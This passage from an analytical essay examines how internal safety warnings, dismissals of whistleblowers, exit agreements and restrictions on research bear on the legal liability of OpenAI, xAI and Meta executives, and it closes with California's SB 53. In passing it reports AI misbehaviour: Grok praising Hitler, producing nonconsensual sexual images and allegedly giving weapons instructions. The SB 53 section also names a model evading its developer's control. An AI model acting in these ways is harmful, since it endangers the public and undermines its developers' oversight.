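Florida is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a different attack, in which a gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the investigation after state prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the accused man, Phoenix Ikner. NPR described it as continuing in September 2026, and WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) also mentioned the inquiry into possible charges at the end of that month. News outlets have not reported any charges since.

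Internal warnings are more prominent in Florida's separate civil suit, which Attorney General Uthmeier filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. Announcing the suit, he said they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" and accused the company of suppressing internal ones. These allegations are untested, and in the complaint his office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation on information and belief. On 28 September, the office asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

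A criminal case would be harder to win because a charge of helping Ikner would generally require an intention to help, and a warning that ChatGPT could be dangerous does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew what he was planning. Uthmeier may see this difficulty, since in September he said he would push for new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

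Victims' families and survivors of the Florida shooting have sued OpenAI too. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in late November to dismiss their amended claims. If the suits reach discovery, they could show whether anyone at OpenAI had reviewed Ikner's conversations before the attack. Prosecutors would need evidence of such a review to argue that an executive had overruled a warning about him.

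## xAI and OpenAI: employees who say they were dismissed after warning

The OpenAI reviewers who reportedly wanted to call the police seem to have kept their jobs, unlike Devin Kim, who sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026. He alleged that his supervisor had fired him for raising safety concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 partly because he had shared a security memo with board members, which OpenAI denies.

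### What Kim says he warned about

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built the software it used to collect training data. After a promotion that December, he reported to Jimmy Ba, a company cofounder. Most public information about his warnings comes from his own lawyers' *Complaint* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026).

| Date | What Kim says he warned about | Recipients | Form |
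| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser | Not stated |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable instructions for bombs or bioweapons | Ba and Hendrycks | Not stated |
| July 2025 | The same danger, with a proposal for stronger testing and for training Grok to refuse | Keiran Paster, who led a research team | Discussion |
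| August 2025 | Grok discriminated against some racial groups | The legal department, with a copy to Ba | Written report |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress of the project on bias | Elon Musk, xAI's founder | Meeting |

Only the August report is clearly a written warning, and it concerned discrimination. Kim may also have sent emails about weapons, since a complaint does not have to list all the evidence. But if someone used Grok to build a bomb, the August report would do little to prove that anyone at xAI had consciously disregarded that risk. A prosecutor would have to rely on other records or on testimony about what Ba said. Kim says Ba called AI safety "useless" and dismissed the possibility that Grok might help someone make anthrax. If a jury believed Kim, those remarks would be strong evidence that Ba was aware of the risk, but Ba could deny making them.

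Kim's lawyers also cite a federal law against teaching people to make such weapons. That law applies only if the teacher knows the particular student intends to commit a violent crime, so a general warning about Grok would not be enough to convict anyone under it.

Kim's lawyers describe his concerns as prescient, but some of their examples fit better than others. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, some time after Kim had begun warning Ba that it was racially biased. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, xAI blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim's lawyers blame clumsy instructions that xAI gave Grok to correct a supposed bias. Later, Grok generated sexual images of real people without their consent. The closest warning in the complaint dates from December 2024, when Kim complained about resources after the release of Grok's image generator.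 His lawyers don't claim he predicted that kind of misuse.

### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate the results of their bias project in the week of 15 September 2025. On the Friday before, Kim gave Musk a status update. According to Kim, Musk said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not.

On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out" and that they should part ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call, then dismissed him. A human resources representative took his laptop and cut off his access to xAI's systems. That night Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back, but Musk did not reply.

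Kim filed the suit in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. He wants compensation for lost pay and distress, punitive damages, and a declaration that xAI and SpaceX broke the law, but he does not ask for his job back. He sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The timing may have been meant to pressure the company to settle. The suit also came months after what Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) called a global uproar over Grok's sexual images.

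xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to The Spokesman-Review's request for comment, and news outlets have not reported a reply or a ruling since. Ba is not a defendant. He left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto, Financial Express reports. His interests may now differ from the company's, and he could say that he was doing what Musk wanted.

xAI could claim privilege over the August report because Kim sent it to the legal department, although the claim would be weaker if he wrote the report mainly for engineers. xAI also has his laptop, so he may need discovery to get a copy of it.

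### Knowledge that stops at a middle manager

Kim says that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba failed to follow those directives. If so, a prosecutor would have a better case against Ba, who heard the warnings, than against Musk. A chief executive who orders tests and assumes his staff are running them is negligent at worst, unless he has reason to suspect otherwise.

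By this account, though, Ba did not keep everything from Musk, who heard about the bias project three days before the dismissal. Kim also says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required by European law, and that Musk had to intervene. After that, Musk had some reason to doubt what Ba told him about safety. Kim's lawyers include Musk in a general list of people who received Kim's complaints, but their detailed account of the weapons warnings names only Ba, Hendrycks and Paster.

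A warning that stops at a senior manager also protects the chief executive more than it protects the company, because US courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. The *Model Penal Code* makes it harder to convict a company of most ordinary crimes, since it requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it. A founder who supervises research would probably count as such an agent.

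The law gives a manager in Ba's position a reason to pass warnings on. If he forwards a memo to his boss, who then decides to go ahead, the boss shares the responsibility. If he keeps it to himself, he may be the most senior person who provably knew. So the threat of prosecution could help safety staff even when their manager disagrees, because he would want somebody else to make the decision.

Kim describes a manager who did the opposite. Ba may not have cared about legal risk. Kim says Ba thought "AI will kill us all anyway" and wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Or Ba may have worried more about Musk than about a court. Each report that reached Musk was potential evidence that Ba had disobeyed him, and Musk had just questioned Ba's grasp of model evaluation. If Ba did fear Musk more, Kim's warnings gave him some leverage, but it came from Musk's authority over Ba,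 and it also gave Ba a motive to get rid of Kim.

Kim's account of Musk may be too generous. Kim's own lawyers say Musk wanted Grok to reject anything he considered "woke", and they link that goal to the instructions they blame for the Hitler posts. A manager may reasonably wonder which of his boss's orders matter more.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo the year before, warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He said that he shared the memo with some board members after a security incident, and that human resources then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

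OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he says the stated reason was a leak. He had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing documents this way was common at OpenAI. He also says the company told him that the memo was why it fired him for the leak rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

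Aschenbrenner may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have forgiven if he had never written the memo. The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees who shared similar documents. His account becomes much more believable if it only reprimanded them, but if it usually fired them, the memo probably made little difference.

Unlike Kim's planned presentation, his memo had already reached directors with the power to overrule the chief executive.

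### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that permanently barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Vox published an investigation on 17 May, and the next day Altman said OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company then told former employees that it had never done so. It promised to drop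 the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and to release people who had already signed, except where the clause was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed, but AIWI counts only five who have publicly said that OpenAI released them.

Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision that let OpenAI take back equity. Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provision and approved it. Signing a document makes it hard to claim ignorance of its terms, though people do sign contracts they haven't read closely.

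With the agreements, OpenAI could keep former employees quiet at little expense, because it was threatening to take away something they had already earned. In the earlier invented example, an agreement that completely silenced the dismissed engineer would remove the added risk of conviction, lowering the total cost of sidelining from 50 units to 40.

A private contract generally cannot stop someone from testifying under subpoena, but it can keep prosecutors and plaintiffs from learning whom to subpoena. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The commission has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint.

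Former employees still could not speak freely after OpenAI withdrew the exit agreements. Kokotajlo noted that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. In October 2024 OpenAI published an internal policy that prohibits retaliation, but AIWI objects that the company has not ruled out using privilege to keep its investigations out of discovery. An employee who follows the official procedure might therefore create a record that never reaches a court.

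AIWI also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scored AI companies in January 2026 on whether their confidentiality terms allow safety whistleblowing. Anthropic got ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google got seven, and xAI got zero. The zero means that xAI had not publicly disclosed any such protection, but it does not prove that its contracts forbid warnings.

### How the timing of a dismissal affects the evidence

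| When the company removes the employee | What this can prevent | What evidence is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before anyone mentions a specific danger | Executives ever suspecting it | Very little |
| After a spoken warning | A written warning | Witnesses' memories |
| After a written warning to a supervisor | Senior executives learning of it | Proof of what the supervisor was told |
| After a written warning to the chief executive | Further warnings from the same person | Proof of what the chief executive was told |

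Lochridge's dismissal by OceanGate belongs in the last row. Aschenbrenner's is similar, except that his memo went to directors. Kim's case is harder to place. His report had reached Ba and the legal department, and he had briefed Musk on the project, but he had not yet given the demonstration. The demonstration could have shown the findings to several leaders on a known date, making it hard for any of them to claim ignorance later. But the dismissal came about a month too late to keep xAI from learning about Grok's bias.

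A dismissal soon after a warning can also become evidence against the executive who ordered it. He will find it harder to claim that he never read the warning, and a jury may infer that he wanted to hide it. That inference is weaker if he openly disagreed with the author, as Rush did, because an executive may fire someone he honestly thinks is wrong. It is stronger if he gave a false reason for the dismissal or tried to recover copies of the document.

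Warning more than one person also helps an employee. Kim had written a report on bias and told at least seven people, so he was better protected on that issue than he seems to have been on weapons. On the night of his dismissal he could still write to Musk, but by then a detailed warning might have looked like an attempt to save his job.

### Quieter ways to sideline people

A company can also keep its critics on the payroll and make them less effective. This leaves less evidence than a dismissal and often has an innocent explanation.

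One method is to withhold information, as OceanGate's director of engineering did when Lochridge asked for the viewport's test records. Lochridge could at least note the refusal in his report, but an employee who doesn't know that records exist can't report that they were withheld.

Leaving people out of meetings is harder to document, because the only trace may be a list of invitations. Kim does not claim he was left out, and he still met with Musk on the Friday before Ba fired him. Exclusion would matter most for someone who gives her warnings aloud, because she would lose the people who could hear them and later confirm what she said.

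A company may also close a team or deny it resources. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Losing both leaders is an ordinary reason to reorganise, so the closure is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to silence anyone. But it left no separate team whose leaders could object on its behalf.

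Kim's lawyers say that most of xAI's safety team left after his dismissal, but they do not say how many people left or why. If the others left because he was fired, that one dismissal led to the loss of most of the team.

### Why a dismissal after a warning may have another cause

*Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, describes the central question as whether Kim lost his job because of his concerns or for a legitimate reason such as performance. The order of events alone cannot settle this, since people who raise safety concerns also get fired for ordinary reasons.

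Suppose 100 employees each give one safety warning in a year. The company dismisses five of them for unrelated reasons and three because of their warnings. If we know only that an employee gave a warning and was dismissed that year, the chance that the company retaliated against her is three in eight.

Now suppose all three retaliatory dismissals happen within three days of the warning, while the other five are spread randomly over the year. On average, only 0.04 unrelated dismissals would fall within three days of a warning, so a dismissal that quick is almost certainly retaliation. But if each employee warns every two weeks, those three-day periods cover about a fifth of the year. About one unrelated dismissal would then fall inside them, and the chance that a dismissal within three days is retaliation drops to roughly three in four.

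Kim complained over a period of nine months, so a dismissal on many other dates would also have come soon after a complaint. But the briefing with Musk and the planned demonstration make 15 September more suspicious than most dates. One of the statutes Kim is suing under, a California law, presumes retaliation if an employer acts within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

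An employee may also write warnings to protect herself because she already expects to be fired. That is unlikely for Kim, who says he began complaining the month xAI promoted him.

xAI may have had other motives for firing Kim. Ba said the project was not working out, and he may have believed it. Kim's own lawyers allege that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. If saving money was the main motive, the firing could still be a breach of contract, but it would be weaker evidence of how xAI treats warnings.

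Hendrycks could be Kim's most useful witness. Kim says Hendrycks told him that Ba repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal, and shifting explanations often suggest the first one was false. xAI will probably question Hendrycks's independence, because he helped found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that made Kim its president the week before Kim sued. Any messages Ba sent between the Friday briefing and the Monday dismissal would be better evidence, and Kim will probably need discovery to get them.

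## Meta: internal warnings as trial evidence and the incentive to write less

Kim will need discovery to find out what Ba wrote about him. Plaintiffs suing Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, already have many of the company's internal documents, and in 2026 a New Mexico jury saw some of them. Former researchers say that by then Meta had spent several years getting its staff to produce fewer of them.

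### Béjar's email to Zuckerberg

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned in 2019 as a part-time consultant on user safety. On 5 October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had leaked internal documents, testified to a Senate subcommittee about Instagram's harm to teenagers. That evening Béjar emailed the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, copying Sheryl Sandberg, who ran operations, Chris Cox, who ran products, and Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram.

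In *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*, Béjar (2021) reported that 51% of Instagram users said they had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and Instagram took it down in 2% of the reported cases. That makes two removals for every 10,000 users with a bad experience. Among 13-to-15-year-olds, 21.8% said someone had bullied them that week and 24.4% said they had received unwanted advances.

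His main point was that Meta tracked "prevalence", the share of what users saw that broke its rules, but much of what upset people broke no rule. Someone had written "Get back to the kitchen" under his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars, and all she could do was delete the comment or block the person who wrote it. He asked for research into which content caused bad experiences and how much of it violated policy, and for features that would tell people when their behaviour was unwelcome.

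The email had a date, named recipients, survey figures and specific requests, so it was a better record than most warnings. It was also very polite. Béjar wrote that he might be wrong and that Zuckerberg and his team "care deeply" about users, and a defence lawyer would want a jury to hear both remarks.

The email is most useful against Meta's public statements. In his Senate testimony, Béjar (2023) said that senior managers were publicly reporting data that "grossly understated" how often users came to harm. Any recipient who reassured parents with the prevalence figures alone after 5 October had already been told of a second measure that looked much worse. That is good evidence of deception, but weaker evidence that anyone knew a particular feature would injure a particular child.

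Béjar has said that Sandberg replied sympathetically and Mosseri met with him, but that Zuckerberg never answered. Fortune (2023) also reported his complaint that his warnings had gone unheeded. As with Miller's email at Uber, the lack of a reply leaves it unclear whether Zuckerberg read the message. That doubt matters less here because Béjar had raised the problem with the other three executives in the preceding weeks. In November 2023 senators asked Zuckerberg for every reply to the email and every forwarded copy, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (2023). Those records would show who had read it and what they thought.

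### What the verdicts established about knowledge

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, and Béjar testified at the trial. On 24 March 2026, after about seven hours of deliberation, the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and unfairly exploited children's inexperience, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

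Torrez said afterwards that executives had "disregarded warnings from their own employees", according to Cox Media Group's *Jury orders Meta to pay $375 million over child safety violations* (2026). The jury did not have to find this to decide that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The act covers misleading statements that a business "knowingly made", but in *Stevenson v. Louis Dreyfus* (1991) the state's supreme court read this to include statements that reasonable care would have shown to be misleading. The civil penalties do require a willful violation, but one juror told CBN News, in *Social Media Giant Gets Smacked with Massive Fine for Failing to Protect*, that she didn't believe Meta was harming children intentionally, only that it could be doing more.

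| Decision in 2026 | Outcome | What it says about knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Mexico jury, child safety, March | $375 million for misleading statements and unconscionable practices | Willful violations of consumer law by the company |
| Los Angeles jury, addiction, March | $6 million from Meta and YouTube for harm to a user | Little, unless part of the sum was punitive |
| New Mexico judge, child safety, August | $567 million and measures to protect young users | Nothing new, since this stage concerned remedies |
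| New Mexico jury, privacy, September | Meta lied willfully on 26 occasions | A direct finding on state of mind, but about other subjects |

The Los Angeles case was the first social media addiction case decided by an American jury, according to one of the plaintiff's trial lawyers (Lanier, 2026, *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*). The jurors had to decide whether Instagram and YouTube were designed to addict children and whether the companies had failed to warn families. Such claims usually depend on what a company should have known. If any of the $6 million in damages was punitive, the jury must also have applied the stricter California test that OpenAI faces in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

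The judge in Torrez's case issued the August order, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The September verdict came from a separate New Mexico case. That case concerned data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and Facebook's investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, so Béjar's warning has little bearing on the verdict.

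More than a dozen states were also trying a deception case against Meta in federal court in California that August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers will decide the case herself, with an advisory jury. Meta called the states' claims "unsubstantiated" and their financial demands disproportionate, according to GigaLaw's *Meta Calls State Claims in Addiction Trial 'Unsubstantiated'*.

These verdicts and orders were all against companies, and none sends an executive to prison or makes one pay. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so the jury's $375 million equals about 16 hours of it, and the judge's order brings the total to about 41 hours. Meta said it would appeal the March verdict. The larger threat is the thousands of related cases pending in California, which could cost it billions. A Delaware court has ruled that Meta's insurers do not have to cover those costs, according to the Los Angeles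 Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026). Liability policies often exclude deliberate conduct, so a company with many internal warnings on file may lose its insurance coverage as well as the case.

### What researchers say Meta did after Haugen

Two former Meta researchers testified to the Senate in September 2025 that the company had reacted to Haugen's leak by restricting research. One of them, Cayce Savage, led research on young people's safety in virtual reality (VR) and left in 2023. She wrote in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that Meta assigned her a "legal counterpart" who decided what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She said Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were suffering in VR, and made her feel that pressing the matter would risk her job.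 She doubted she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later.

Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, said in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that lawyers reviewed research plans, data and reports at every stage. He said they also controlled topics, survey questions and methods, could stop a study while it was running, and softened or deleted findings afterwards. According to Sattizahn, Meta also had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that the company could claim not to know about them.

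His most specific example is a survey in which 44% of VR users reported harm within the past three weeks. Among women, 47% said the harm had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men. He said Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm because it had decided the answers were too "risky" to know. He also said Meta told him to erase evidence from research in Germany that strangers were demanding sex acts and nude photos from children.

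*Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports the allegation that the lawyers aimed to establish "plausible deniability". Neither statement names an executive who gave such an order, and both witnesses were openly campaigning for new laws. But Sattizahn told senators that six current and former researchers had submitted sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

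Meta called the claims at the heart of the hearing "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said they rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports her reply that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its VR division since early 2022. She also denied that Meta had a blanket ban on research about children under 13, and said that European privacy law required it to delete data collected from them without a parent's consent, according to TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*

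The 180 studies are good evidence that Meta did not ban safety research in general, but neither witness had quite alleged that it did. Meta could have approved all 180 and still refused the few others that would have counted children or measured harm to them. The privacy law is a plausible reason to delete a recording of a ten-year-old, but it does not explain why Meta would drop questions about distress from a survey.

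Exposure also did some good, by Savage's account. She wrote that educating parents became a priority at Instagram only after Haugen's disclosure, and that Meta built parental controls for VR only under pressure from regulators, though she considered those controls rushed and inadequate. If she is right, the leak led Meta both to add safety features and to stop looking for some of the problems those features were meant to solve.

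### The crime-fraud exception

Attorney-client privilege would normally protect the confidential advice Meta's lawyers gave about research. The crime-fraud exception removes that protection when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or further a crime or fraud. The party seeking the advice does not have to prove the crime first. In the District of Columbia, it must show probable cause that the client consulted the lawyer for that purpose and misused the advice. Some courts require more, such as proof that misuse is more likely than not.

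The District had sued Meta in 2023 for deceiving consumers about young people's safety. Its lawyers found four messages between Meta researchers that described legal advice and told Meta about them, and Meta demanded them back. The District asked the court to rule that it could keep the messages. Two days after the hearing, the District added the researchers' Senate testimony to its request, according to MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025).

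Judge Yvonne Williams read the messages privately and ruled for the District on 23 October 2025. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes what they contained:

- In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
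- The third described efforts by lawyers to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The fourth recounted advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which the researchers had planned to give to executives.

The fourth matters most for the leverage argument, because such advice could stop a warning before it reached decision-makers. Williams rejected two of the District's other arguments, but held that the lawyers' advice could obscure Meta's liability while related lawsuits were under way. She said she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta called the advice routine and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

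Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion from Williams. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal magistrate judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state judge held that privilege covers lawyers' advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

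Williams and the Californian judges disagreed about what counts as hiding the truth. Williams asked whether the advice would make Meta's liability harder to see, while the Californian judges asked whether any existing evidence had disappeared. The Californian test is clearer and better protects ordinary legal advice, since almost any lawyer who reduces a client's risk could be said to obscure liability. But cancelling a study before it starts destroys no evidence, so under that test a company can keep its lawyers' reasons for cancelling it confidential.

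On 16 July the D.C. Court of Appeals refused Meta's request to overturn Williams's orders. The judges would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Her orders therefore stand, but the higher court has not adopted her reasoning. In June the magistrate judge in California again refused to apply the exception but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

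During the states' trial, Gonzalez Rogers found a simpler route that requires no suspicion of fraud. MLex (2026) reports that on 25 August she gave the states the full record of a chat from 7 July 2023, ruling that Meta had blacked out business advice from its lawyers, not legal advice. Privilege doesn't cover a lawyer deciding which studies a company will run, because that is a manager's job. The chat has the same date as the latest of the four documents in Williams's case, so it may be the same conversation.

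### Google's "Communicate with Care"

Google had for years trained its employees in similar caution through a course called "Communicate with Care". In 2022 the Justice Department complained in its antitrust case over Google's search engine that the course taught staff to protect sensitive emails by adding a lawyer, a privilege label and a request for advice. Often the lawyer never replied, which suggests that nobody wanted the advice. Google also told employees to avoid terms such as "market share", and its internal chat program deleted many messages after 24 hours by default.

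Three federal judges criticised these practices in cases that Google lost. James Donato, who heard a suit by the games company Epic, found in 2023 that Google had not kept chats it should have. He told the jury it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that Google's lawyers had first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged and later handed them over as not privileged. He was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. But he imposed no sanctions, because sanctions would not have changed his view of Google's liability.

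Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in 2025, thought the company's misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions. She too imposed none, because she had found enough evidence without the missing messages.

These outcomes offer only limited reassurance. An antitrust plaintiff can prove most of its case from contracts, prices and market shares, so Google lost even though its employees had been careful about what they wrote. In a prosecution that depends on what an executive knew, the missing messages might have been the only evidence. The one penalty was for deleting chats that Google had a duty to keep. American litigation rules require companies to preserve relevant records once they expect a lawsuit, but generally do not require anyone to create them.

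### Advice to write carefully and advice to write less

Some advice about what employees should write is good, even though it looks suspicious in a lawsuit. The Chamber's brief points out that lawyers routinely ask employees not to present speculation as the company's conclusion, and not to write things like "this is negligence" if they have no legal training. An engineer who writes that a valve leaked in three of ten tests has given a better warning than one who calls the leak criminal. Her warning is also better evidence, because the defence will find it harder to dismiss her as a hothead. Writing carefully therefore does not reduce an employee's leverage.

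| Practice | What executives learn | What a court can still get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking authors to separate facts from opinions | The full warning | The full warning |
| Sending warnings through lawyers | Whatever the lawyers pass on | The facts, by questioning the author, and the messages if privilege fails |
| Discouraging written records | What people tell them in person | Witnesses' memories |
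| Not doing the research | Nothing new | Proof that nobody looked, and sometimes who refused |

Good advice on editing a document can reasonably be judged by whether the edited version gives readers the same facts. Removing findings because investigators might use them plainly fails that test. Other edits are harder to judge. Sattizahn says Meta told him to describe the harm in VR as an industry-wide problem and not to tie it to Meta. A survey of Meta's own users can't show whether other companies' headsets are any safer, so a lawyer could fairly object to a claim that the problem was unique to Meta, but would have no good reason to remove the fact that it happened on Meta's product.

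Sending a warning through lawyers can also be legitimate, because an employee may need to know whether something is illegal. *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* reports that Meta suggested involving lawyers in sensitive research for a different reason, so that privilege would shield it from "adverse parties". Labeling something as legal review does not by itself make it privileged. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case over AI training data, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered disclosure of entries by an employee who had set a ticket's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW" but was only carrying out a business policy.

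### Whether willful blindness reaches an executive who never asked

The easiest of these escapes is not doing the research. In the invented example, when no memo existed, the executive's best choice was to ship. If nobody investigates, there is no memo to write, and she never has to dismiss anyone. The doctrine of willful blindness is meant to cover this, but it applies only if she personally believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

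Suppose an executive saw that 44% of VR users had reported harm, and then ordered the questions about distress removed because the answers would be risky to know. She would meet both conditions, because the survey had given her strong reason to believe that users were suffering, and removing the questions was a deliberate step. A prosecutor would still need to identify her and have a record or witness showing that she gave the order.

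The number of children using Meta's headsets is a less certain case. Savage says it was common knowledge inside Meta that VR was full of children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act regulates services aimed at children under 13, but it covers a general-audience service only if the operator has actual knowledge that a user is that young. In a September 2025 letter to Zuckerberg, published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators wrote that Meta's legal staff had reportedly turned down research partly to avoid such knowledge. An executive who blocked a count of underage users surely suspected that there were many. It is harder to say whether that suspicion amounts to knowing that any particular account belonged to a child, and Meta's lawyers would certainly raise the question.

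An executive who approved a rule in late 2021 requiring lawyers to review all sensitive research would be much safer from liability. If a child was harmed three years later in a way nobody at the company had studied, the executive's general fear of leaks and embarrassing findings would not amount to a belief about that danger.

Large companies make this harder because they split the two conditions among different people. A researcher strongly suspects a problem but has no power to order a study. The lawyer who refuses the study has no authority over the product, and the executive who controls the product never hears about the problem. The company may still have to pay, but a court can't convict the executive based on what other people suspected.

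Not looking gives an executive less protection where the law covers what she should have known, as New Mexico's does for misleading statements. The mine-safety test in Blankenship's case is also looser than a test of actual knowledge. People remember the studies they were not allowed to do. Sattizahn told the Senate that after Meta destroyed recordings and notes, the only real evidence left was what the researchers knew. He and Savage then testified about it in public. Their testimony can show that Meta refused to look, but not what it would have found.

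The doctrine is weakest against an executive who inherits the review process. She took no steps to avoid learning anything, and may sincerely believe the company's research is thorough.

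## Laws that require warnings to be received and answered

An executive who never asks about a danger is hard to convict, but a legislature can require her company to tell her about it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires this of the largest AI developers. The United Kingdom instead makes named bank executives responsible for particular parts of the business, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must answer its own dissenting staff in writing.

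### Who can report under SB 53

The statute (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have started training a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties, including the anonymous reporting channel, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. xAI has probably become large since then, because the revenue of its parent, SpaceX, counts toward the threshold.

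The law gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. LawAI thinks a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. A covered employee can report a danger even if no law has been broken.

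But the danger must be very large. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
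- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

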